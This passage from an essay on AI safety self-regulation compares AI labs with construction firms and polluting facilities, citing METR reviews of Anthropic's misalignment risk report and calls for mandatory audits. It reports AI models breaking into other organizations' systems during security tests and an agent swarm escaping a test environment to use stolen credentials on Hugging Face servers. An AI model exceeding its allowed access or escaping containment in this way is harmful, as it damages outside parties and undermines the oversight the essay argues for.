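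METR has tried to do this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

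Similarly, a builder could have a spotless record because the crew had not yet started on the high floors. The record would be accurate, but it would be little evidence of whether the safety program worked.

The terms of the review also show how much outside checking depends on the company. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part. It cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the publication process changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for a later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That review again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

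Anthropic deserves credit for letting in reviewers who might disagree with it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But a company can also refuse to let reviewers in. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to," and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

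Outside scrutiny can help even before the outsider has found anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only after it began assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that its search had missed. That break-in happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. A construction company would learn of a fall from a scaffold much sooner. SB 53's 15-day deadline does not address this delay, because the 15 days begin when the company discovers an incident.

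Those break-ins also harmed people who had no part in running the tests. So did the one that METR investigated for OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Unlike a carpenter who ignores a bad walkway, an AI researcher who ignores a badly sealed test environment usually won't be the one who gets hurt. In this respect AI is closer to air pollution than to construction, which makes Short and Toffel's finding more relevant to it than anything in Rees: facilities that promised to police themselves were more likely to improve when regulators watched them closely. (A large enough catastrophe would reach the researchers too, but everybody else would bear nearly all of the harm.)

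The committees also had many chances to learn, because they met every week and the same sorts of hazard kept coming back. AI companies now have some small failures to learn from too. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which is how a good safety committee responds to a near miss. Learning from small failures helps less with a disaster that has no small version, or one so large that there is no second chance. Statistics won't settle whether self-regulation works at AI companies, because Levine's team needed hundreds of firms to detect the effect of an inspection, and there are fewer frontier labs than there were CCP sites.
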